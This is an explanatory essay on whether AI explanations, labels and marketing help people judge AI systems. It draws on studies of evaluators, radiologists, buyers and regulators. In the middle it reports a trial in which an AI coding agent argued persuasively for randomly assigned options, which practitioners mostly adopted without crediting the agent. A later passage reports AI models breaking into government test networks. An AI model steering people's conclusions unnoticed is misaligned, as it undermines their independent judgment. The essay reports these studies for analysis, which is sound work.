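The team became less positive about the AI's written reasons from one version of the paper to the next. The first version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that evaluators with AI advice rejected entries 9 percentage points more often than those without. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* took this as a sign of more rigorous evaluation. A year later, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that advice with reasons and advice without them both led to better decisions than no advice, but that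 the reasons brought no improvement over recommendations alone.

In the latest version, only the bare recommendations improve decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that written reasons did not improve them "despite inducing higher compliance". The 2025 and 2026 versions agree that adding reasons did not help, but differ on whether people who read them still did better than people with no AI. Both versions describe the same experiment, so the answer probably depends on how the researchers analysed the decisions. The finding that reasons added nothing is better supported.

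The damage in the latest version comes mainly from rejections. Evaluators were especially likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejecting an entry and gave reasons, and they rejected more entries that a panel of experts would have kept. They also made fewer of what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, gives some figures from this version. Evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without reasons, and 54% of the time when they did not see it. If the advice never pushed anyone away from GPT-4's view, it changed nearly half of the decisions on which evaluators would otherwise have disagreed with GPT-4 (about 21 of 46 in every hundred decisions). Since overall agreement was about the same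 with and without reasons, the reasons seem mostly to have changed which recommendations evaluators followed.

In a first round, rejecting a good entry is usually a worse mistake than passing a weak one, because a weak entry faces more scrutiny later but nobody reconsiders a rejected one. The balance can be different in fraud detection or compliance, where an organisation may want its staff to err on the side of caution, and the researchers suggest that written reasons might be useful there.

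Another limitation is that the study measured quality by agreement with four experts, so an evaluator who correctly spotted a good idea that the panel disliked would have counted as wrong. In the first version of the paper, Lane and colleagues noted that the quality of a creative idea is often hard to measure even after someone has carried it out.

In that version, the effect of GPT-4's reasons also depended on the type of criterion. Reasons made no difference to how often people followed GPT-4 on objective criteria, which an evaluator could settle from facts in the application. On subjective criteria, which were a matter of opinion, both experts and non-experts followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Evaluators who clicked around more after GPT-4 had failed an entry on an objective criterion were also more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had its reasons.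 They may have been checking those reasons against the application, but people who already disagreed would also have had more cause to click.

Even specialists are open to influence when a decision is subjective. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom* reports a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for whichever one a coin flip had selected. Participants, who did not know about the coin, chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

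Neither option was wrong, so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake. But the coin flip settled most of the analysis, and hardly any participants' accounts of their work showed this. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A reader of such a report would see a specialist's reasoning and not know that a different coin flip would probably have produced a different report.

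*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends withholding the AI's reasons from people who screen new ideas. It also suggests having the AI make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it, which might offset the tendency to reject ideas. The MIT Solve experiment supports the first recommendation for early screening but did not test the second.

### How radiologists handled tools that gave no reasons

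In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how professionals used AI that gave no reasons for its outputs. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months in three radiology departments of a large US teaching hospital. They followed 40 radiologists through over 1,000 cases, some with AI and some without. Each department had its own neural-network tool with good published results. The radiologists had to form their own opinion before looking at the tool's output.

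| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool showed | A circle on a suspicious spot | Shapes on suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| What the radiologist could examine | CT scans in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand and a textbook |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight of these a day, among 40–50 other cases |
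| Usual response to disagreement | Investigated, and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result | Looked again at the same images and kept the original answer |

In all three departments, the tools disagreed with the radiologists in most of the cases the researchers observed, and the disagreement made the radiologists less sure of themselves. A breast radiologist said one marked area looked just like the normal tissue beside it. The bone-age tool gave results like 11 years and 8 months. Radiologists report bone age in whole years, and they couldn't see how anyone would arrive at the extra months.

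Only the lung radiologists regularly used their tool. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist found three unexpected circles on a scan, investigated each, accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this an "AI interrogation practice". The radiologists still didn't know why the tool had circled a spot, but they could often answer the more important question of whether there was a nodule there.

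The lung radiologists valued the tool enough to spend extra time on it. When its results failed to load for one scan, a radiologist asked a technician for them and worked on another case while she waited. She then learned of a technical fault and reluctantly wrote the report without the tool. In the breast department, by contrast, most marks seemed to be false alarms, and each took time the radiologists did not have.

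None of the three tools explained its outputs, so opacity alone can't account for the differences between the departments. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other factors: whether the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could look at. The lung tool was better able to reduce uncertainty, and the radiologists using it had more evidence to look at and probably more time. But three departments are too few to show which factor was decisive, and the lung tool may simply have made more useful suggestions.

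The researchers also did not know the patients' outcomes, so they could not say whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore their tool. One radiologist ordered more tests on an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague later judged the area harmless. The tool may have been right, and an explanation might have spared the patient a second visit. But an explanation might equally have persuaded the radiologist to overlook a cancer in another case.

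The bone-age tool's developers could have produced maps showing which parts of the x-ray mattered most to its answer, but the hospital's version didn't include them. The radiologists had wondered aloud whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which some of them considered a poor guide. They might have been able to find out from a map.

A small experiment in another field suggests that experts can use that sort of information. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep-medicine professionals marked brief interruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They had help from a black-box AI on some recordings and, on others, from a transparent version that also showed its confidence and which signals had most influenced it. When the professionals used the AI to review marks they had already made, their typical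 accuracy on individual events was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the black box.

The professionals took longer with the transparent version, and seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. However, the sample was very small, and Kraft and colleagues scored the professionals against the same clinical standard used to train the AI, so those who agreed with the AI more often would tend to score higher, whether or not the explanations had helped them judge it.

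Radiology's tools have improved since 2019. Knowable Magazine describes AI that matches or exceeds the performance of human physicians, while the number of radiologists continues to grow. But the basic difficulty remains. In an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and the physician Eric Topol argue for giving AI and radiologists separate tasks, because the current arrangement is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles would spare radiologists from reconciling two opinions on every scan. However, nobody would check the AI's work case by case, so hospitals would need other evidence that it is reliable.

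### The Apple Card dispute

The radiologists could look at the scan again, but a bank's customers usually have only the decision and whatever the bank tells them about it.

In November 2019, people complained publicly that the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, gave women much lower credit limits than their husbands. One woman's limit was a twentieth of her husband's, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. When she complained, Apple's representatives reportedly said "It's just the algorithm" and told her they didn't know why her limit was lower but were sure it was not discrimination.

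That reply was bound to fail because someone who doesn't know why a model made a decision can't promise that sex had nothing to do with it. The customers' suspicion was reasonable, but the lack of an explanation was not evidence of discrimination. The woman could not have told whether the bank had relied on her sex, on some other fact that tends to differ between men and women, or on an ordinary difference between two people's credit records.

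In March 2021, New York's Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, which found no unlawful discrimination against women in data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar results. The department thought many of the complaints arose because couples who shared their finances expected the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each person's income, debts and credit history separately.

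The regulator did criticise Apple and Goldman Sachs for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The bank could give the regulator reasons for the decisions that people had complained about, so a good deal of the opacity was in how the bank communicated with customers. The staff who took the calls either did not have the reasons or could not pass them on. The remedy for this kind of opacity is disclosure, which would not have required the bank to use a simpler model.

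A prompt explanation would probably have calmed many of the customers, but it couldn't have answered the wider accusation. Suppose the bank had told a woman that her limit was low because she had few accounts in her own name. Even if that explanation were accurate, she would still not know whether the bank treated men with equally few accounts the same way. Finding out requires comparing many men and women, and only the bank or a regulator has the data. The regulator's comparison did not explain any individual woman's limit.

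The report also took about sixteen months. By then, many people had heard the claim that the Apple Card discriminated against women, and probably fewer have heard about the report.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The regulator had to judge the bank's model by how it treated many applicants, because there is no test of whether a single credit limit is correct. Readers can check a mathematical proof itself instead of trusting its source.

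On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force, the equations can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. No person could follow all the computation inside the networks that found it, but no one needs to, because a computer has checked the proof.

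A person or an AI first writes the proof in a formal language that makes every step explicit. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules. If a line states that x² is greater than zero, for example, the program rejects the proof unless an earlier line shows that x is a nonzero real number. Fluent writing does not affect the result, though it apparently influenced the evaluators at MIT Solve.

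A reader still has to trust the checking program, but many other people use it, and its core can be small enough for specialists to inspect. The reader also has to know exactly what the proof establishes. OpenAI's theorem about blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations includes an outside force acting on the fluid. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up without such a force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Someone who knew only that a computer had accepted each proof could easily confuse the two results, so a person has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the intended question.

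Checking the proof also leaves open some questions about its source. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but it contains no evidence of how the agents came to try the method, which people would need to settle who deserves credit.

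Some results are easy to check even without a special program. By July 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Fable had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain formulas can be reversed by other formulas of the same kind. A reader can confirm by algebra that the conjecture fails, but it remains unclear how anyone would think of the example. Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) to work out why the example succeeds, after its correctness was no longer in doubt. He noted that it was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

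### Why a conference still wants authors who understand

Mathematicians and computer scientists want a proof to show which idea made it work and where else they might use that idea, as well as to establish that the theorem is true. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has written this into its experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names.

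The committee objects to papers that no human author can explain, but it has not banned AI, which both authors and reviewers may use. This may partly be a way to protect reviewers' time. The two previous conferences attracted about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. A video takes some effort to make and puts the author's reputation at stake, which should discourage people from submitting whatever their AI produces.

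The rule also makes sense as a check on correctness when a paper has no computer-checked proof. If an author can explain the main steps and account for the gaps, reviewers have some reason to think the argument holds. When a computer has already accepted the proof, the video adds almost no evidence of correctness, but it does show that at least one person can teach the result to others, which the checking program can't show.

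Universities face a similar problem in hiring. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A correct paper used to be fairly good evidence that its author understood the subject, but these faculty members think committees can no longer assume this.

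## How marketing affects belief in systems that buyers cannot inspect

A hospital choosing diagnostic software, or a shopper choosing a phone with an AI assistant, depends heavily on what the seller says. These buyers can't follow how the system works, and they can seldom test it on enough cases to learn how good it is. They usually have nothing comparable to the checking program a mathematician can run when in doubt about an AI's proof.

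### Why hidden quality is bad for a market

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a good AI tool for sorting invoices is worth €100 a year to a small firm and costs €70 to supply, while a poor one is worth €20 and costs €10. If half the tools on sale are poor and buyers can't tell which, a firm will pay at most €60, the average of the two values. That doesn't cover the cost of a good tool, so the makers of good tools leave the market. Once buyers realise that only poor tools remain, they will pay no more than €20.

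Makers of poor tools can advertise them in the same words as makers of good ones. Buyers may eventually learn from experience that a product is bad, but with some goods, which economists call credence goods, they never do. Car repair is a common example, because a driver whose car runs well afterwards still can't tell whether it needed the new part. Much AI advice is similar. A lender that refuses applicants on an AI system's advice, for example, never learns whether they would have repaid.

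In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) tested what helps people judge an algorithm's advice. Participants guessed how many dots were in an image, usually well over a thousand, and could revise their guess after seeing the algorithm's estimate. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the result. Because the dots were sparser there, its estimates were much too low.

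Some participants learned how the algorithm worked and saw which areas it had counted. They followed it less, but their guesses did not improve. Others learned the true number after each of the 16 rounds, and they followed the algorithm less and guessed better. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, concluded that people could not verify the algorithm's quality. The experiment suggests that a record of results is more useful to a buyer than a description of the method. But the seller often holds that record and can choose which parts to publish.

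### A simulated market with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market to see how buyers cope with systems they cannot inspect. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a photograph showed skin cancer or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right, but they faced ten new systems in the next round, so they could not stay with one that had worked.

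The market contained three, six or nine lemons, or bad systems. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons. The high-scoring lemons represented products that do well on a published test but badly on new cases because of flaws in their training data. A low score therefore always meant a lemon, while a high score made a good system more likely but did not guarantee one.

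How encouraging a high score was depended on the number of lemons. With six lemons, four good systems and two lemons had high scores, so a high-scoring system had a 4 in 6 chance of being good. It would be right 4/6 × 90% + 2/6 × 15% = 65% of the time. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so the scores should have changed using the AI from the worse choice to the better one.

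| | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a randomly chosen system is right | 67.5% | 45% | 22.5% |
| How often a high-scoring system is right | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions people handed to an AI (with and without scores combined) | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Extra right answers per ten decisions from seeing scores | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

People used the AI less when lemons were common, but not by nearly enough. With nine lemons, they would have done better to ignore the AI altogether, yet they still delegated a third of their decisions to it. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of practice hardly improved their estimates.

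Seeing the scores changed which AI people picked, but not how often they used one. The scores cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a lemon by about 91% when the market had three lemons, and by about 55% when it had nine.

Another group faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could tell for certain which system was good. They got about three more answers out of ten right than people who saw only names. Very few of them could have matched the good system's 90% accuracy on their own, yet they used it for only 58% of their decisions. Better information helped people choose among AI systems more than it helped them decide whether to use one. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people underused the good system because they were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI.

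The researchers favour compulsory quality labels in a standard format, even if the labels are incomplete. Their results support this, but real buyers would have a harder time than the participants did. In the experiment, scores were reported honestly, and participants knew what share of lemons had high ones. No one can tell a hospital what share of poor products do well on the tests that sellers choose to publish. The lemons were also unusually bad. On a yes-or-no question, anyone could beat a system that is right 15% of the time by doing the opposite of what it recommends. A poor commercial product is more likely to be right fairly often and fail on the cases that matter.

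### Why people who know less about AI may want it more

Unlike the simulated systems, real ones are advertised, and companies have to decide whom to advertise to. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products. All 36 chose people who knew more about AI, but the researchers found across seven studies that people who knew less were generally more willing to use it.

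The first study compared 27 countries, and the other six tested individuals' knowledge of AI with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. To measure willingness, the researchers asked 234 students how much of a writing assignment they would leave to a chatbot, and 401 online workers how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. In three studies, people rated on a seven-point scale whether they would rather have a human or an AI do various tasks.

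In a study of 1,000 people, those with low scores rated AI as less capable than others did and feared it more. But they also agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and reported more awe. Tully and colleagues argue that this sense of magic explains these people's willingness to use AI. Telling a funny story, for example, seems to require a sense of humour, so someone who doesn't know how a language model works may be astonished that a machine can do it. Someone who knows that the model draws on patterns in text is less impressed.

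If so, the link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. The last study tested this with 1,006 people. Half considered tasks such as writing an opinionated editorial, and half considered related but more mechanical tasks, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it for the first kind of task, while those who knew more were keener to use it for the second. Judging by the published coefficients, a typical difference in test scores (one standard deviation) shifted preferences by about 0.35 points for the first kind and about 0.24 points in the opposite direction for the second.

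The reversal is good evidence that the type of task matters, but the evidence that perceptions of magic are the cause is weaker. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, each extra right answer on the test was associated with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI. Perceptions of magic accounted for 0.01 to 0.03 points of that difference, or roughly 10–30%. The analysis also can't show whether seeing AI as magical came before liking it, since people who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical.

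*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) narrows one of the seven findings by reanalysing the data on the 401 online workers separately for each kind of tool. The link was strong for image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. The estimated chance of never having used such a tool rose from 50% among people with very low scores to 82% among those with very high scores. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link's statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

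Inouzhe Valdes concludes that people who know less may have tried a wider range of AI products, which doesn't mean they are keener on AI in general. Careless answers could produce part of the same pattern, because a respondent who clicks at random will do badly on the test and report using tools that most people have never used. Only four people failed the attention check at the start of the survey, but a single early question can't identify everyone who stops reading later.

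Tully and colleagues recommend that companies selling to people who know little about AI consider "promoting an aura of magic around AI", and warn that "efforts to demystify AI may inadvertently reduce its appeal". But they don't want companies to exploit these customers, and they caution in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers, that such customers may overestimate what AI can do.

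The two parts of this advice are hard to follow together. A company that profits when its product seems magical has a reason not to explain it, and the customers it attracts are the least able to notice exaggerated claims. But none of the seven studies taught people about AI and then checked whether they lost interest. The closest evidence comes from the bread-shop experiment, in which people who learned how the AI worked followed its advice less, which cost them money.

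### What the word "AI" does to buyers

In one experiment described in Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term was less inclined to buy the television. Mesut Cicek, the lead author, attributes this to lower emotional trust. The effect was stronger for products that people saw as risky.

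Gursoy, one of Cicek's co-authors, told Fortune (2024) that purchase intention fell whenever the team wrote "AI" rather than "high tech". "High tech" is a flattering phrase, so part of the difference may come from "high tech" raising purchase intention above what a plain description would produce, rather than from "AI" lowering it.

Labels can also lower trust in information. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. Labelling the article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it.

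In other settings, people prefer AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 396 people about companies that used either an AI or a person to enforce moral rules. Purchase intentions were higher with the AI (5.14 versus 4.64 for one type of product, and 4.86 versus 4.48 for a type with more obvious moral risks). In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) let people buy forecasts of stock prices from an algorithm, financial experts or other participants. Buyers offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts and overpaid, because those forecasts were no better than the others.

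Other researchers have borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine and given people an AI that does nothing. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used the same ordinary computer mouse three times, with a different description each time. The researchers described it accurately once and said another time that AI was predicting and smoothing the cursor's movements. In the third version, they said the AI also used the student's heart rate and sweat, and the student rested a hand on a fake sensor. The order varied between students.

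The task was to click back and forth between two targets. Researchers measure the difficulty of such movements with Fitts' law, in which D is the distance to the target and W is its width:

difficulty in bits = log₂(2D ÷ W)

A target 5 mm wide and 80 mm away has a difficulty of log₂(160 ÷ 5) = 5 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.9 seconds has a throughput of 5 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6 bits per second. The measure combines speed with accuracy, because the researchers adjusted the width for how scattered each person's clicks were.

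| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Usability rating afterwards (0–100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

The supposed AI raised expectations by about two points and had no measurable effect on performance. The lower usability rating for the biosensor could be due to chance. In interviews, several students still described the "predictive AI" mouse as smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a trick, even though almost all of them studied technical subjects. The rise in expectations may be somewhat inflated because students had to compare each version with the others, which encouraged higher ratings for the "enhanced" ones. With 28 people, the study could also have missed a small change in performance.

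An earlier study, *AI enhances our performance* (2023), did find a change. People worked with a sham AI that the researchers had described in negative terms, but they still performed better with it and rated it positively. Von Felten and colleagues describe the wider evidence on performance as mixed, with some experiments finding faster reactions and others finding no difference in errors. Experiments have more consistently found raised expectations.

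These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. A shopper can expect an AI television to recommend better films and still not want one at home. Von Felten and colleagues cite work by Langer and others in which people thought a system was more complex and competent when it was labeled "AI" rather than "computer", but in some settings also less fair and less trustworthy. The "AI" label may therefore help sell a stock forecast or a faster mouse, where buyers mainly want competence, but hurt sales of a product that could invade their privacy or injure them. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask the same people about both competence and trust for a range of products.

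### False claims and who catches them

A company can benefit from calling its product AI even if shoppers are wary, because investors may be more enthusiastic about AI. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) cites estimates that start-ups that mention AI attract 15–50% more investment. A dishonest company may also want to hide its use of AI from customers who dislike AI.

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla tested how people react when a company hides its use of AI or falsely claims to use it. They asked 401 Americans to imagine a health insurer whose cover turned out to be worse than they had hoped. The insurer said either that it used AI or that it didn't, and participants then learned whether this was true. People judged an insurer that had secretly used AI more harshly than one that had truthfully said it used none, and felt more betrayed. But they reacted no worse to an insurer that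 had falsely claimed to use AI than to one that really did.

The researchers think people have come to expect boasting, but the study's design allows another explanation. Many people dislike the idea of an AI deciding their insurance claims. When they learned that the boast about using AI was false, they had reason to be annoyed at the lie but relieved that no AI was involved, and these reactions may have cancelled out. When they discovered the secret AI, they had reason to be angry about both the concealment and the AI. A false boast might provoke a stronger reaction if people wanted the product to contain AI.

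Customers also have to discover a lie before they can punish it, and the participants knew about the lie only because the researchers told them. For opaque products, it is largely regulators and prosecutors who have to discover the lies. According to Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published questions in 2023 for companies to consider about their advertising. The questions include whether the company exaggerates what its AI can do, whether it promises that the AI does something better than a product without AI, and whether the product uses AI at all.

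In April 2025, US prosecutors brought a case against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that Saniger had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand and the true rate of automation was practically zero. An investor could not have checked whether the app used AI by placing an order, because the order would have gone through either way.

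Other cases concern claims about how well a real model performs. Also in April 2025, the FTC announced a proposed order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was right only 53% of the time on general text, because its developers had trained it mainly on academic writing. The tool closely resembles the high-scoring lemons in the simulated market, which did well on one kind of test and badly elsewhere.

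In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up). The attorney general's office said the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would either explain how it defined and calculated them or have an independent auditor check them.

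Hospitals could not have checked the claim themselves. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a hospital that read 100,000 summaries would still have a 37% chance of finding no severe errors. To be 95% confident that the rate was below the advertised level, it would need to find no severe errors in about 300,000 summaries. At 500 summaries a day, that would take 600 days, with someone comparing every summary to the patient's records. The result would also depend on which errors counted as severe. The required explanation of the method is therefore useful because it lets a hospital see how many summaries the company examined and who judged them.

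In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and was relying on its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

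A subpoena lets an agency compare a company's public statements about its safeguards with internal records, such as incident reports. Customers can't see those records, and many developers also hide their models' full reasoning traces. Investigators can make the comparison without having to understand how the model works. The subpoena only demands evidence and doesn't establish that the company misled anyone.

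### Claims about a model that few people could test

Companies sometimes make alarming claims about their own products. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access, saying the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Most people who heard about the model could not try it, so they had to decide whether to believe the company.

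Sceptics could reasonably see the announcement as advertising. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is extremely capable, and a restricted launch makes a product seem exclusive. Anthropic chose who could use the model, and outsiders could not easily contradict the company. Many people already distrust AI companies, which makes this reading more tempting.

People could also reasonably see the announcement as a useful warning. If the model could exploit software flaws far better than earlier ones, the people responsible for that software needed time to fix those flaws before attackers had similar tools. Restricting the model also meant giving up sales, at least for a while, which a company is less likely to do for an empty boast. The short delay limits this argument, though. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards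 that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

A company can profit from an accurate warning, so its motive doesn't show whether the claim was true. Outside evidence is more helpful. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

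Anyone acting on the warning needs to know whether the model is better at exploiting software flaws or at finding them. Better exploitation makes it more urgent to patch known flaws, while a model that is better at finding flaws would also endanger software that everyone had thought was safe. Someone who read only that Mythos was a leap in hacking ability could not have known which the evidence supported.

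Epoch AI reviewed public evidence, so it still depended partly on what Anthropic and its partners had chosen to release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that in April Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a set-up error gave the models some extra access.

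These results make the April warning hard to dismiss as hype, though they don't confirm every part of it. The institute got them by giving the models a task with a clear outcome, and didn't need to know how the networks worked inside. A buyer can ask for the same kind of evidence about an ordinary product, provided the seller lets someone independent run the test.

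## What explainability costs in accuracy and capability

A buyer can learn from independent tests how often a model is right without anyone following its reasoning. A buyer who also wants to follow the reasoning may need an interpretable model, and many researchers have assumed that such a model must be less accurate. The measured loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks researchers have found none.

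### A chart with no data behind it

In August 2016, DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The announcement, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The next day, the programme's manager showed applicants a chart of this tension (Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). It plots prediction accuracy against explainability and shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable, and other methods in between.

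Neither axis has units, and the slide is labeled "(notional)". Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) and called it a "notional graph". DARPA therefore never presented it as a measurement, but the idea of a trade-off spread anyway. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) still calls the trade-off "widely assumed" and cites Gunning and Aha's article for it.

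Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that the chart was "not generated by any data" and doubted that anyone could produce it fairly. For example, comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would partly measure 34 years of progress.

Her other objection is that such a chart assumes a fixed set of data. In a real project, analysts use the results to find and correct mistakes in the data, then try again, which is easier when they can see what the model is doing. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets and records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Correcting the data improved the predictions much more, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones. This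 is one researcher's experience, but it shows how a model that is slightly worse on today's data could lead to a better one later.

### Why a simple model can match a complex one

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and found a model with three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. The two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

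The short model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. However, COMPAS is a poor proxy for a deep network. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret model had no advantage over a public one, but it doesn't show whether complexity helps.

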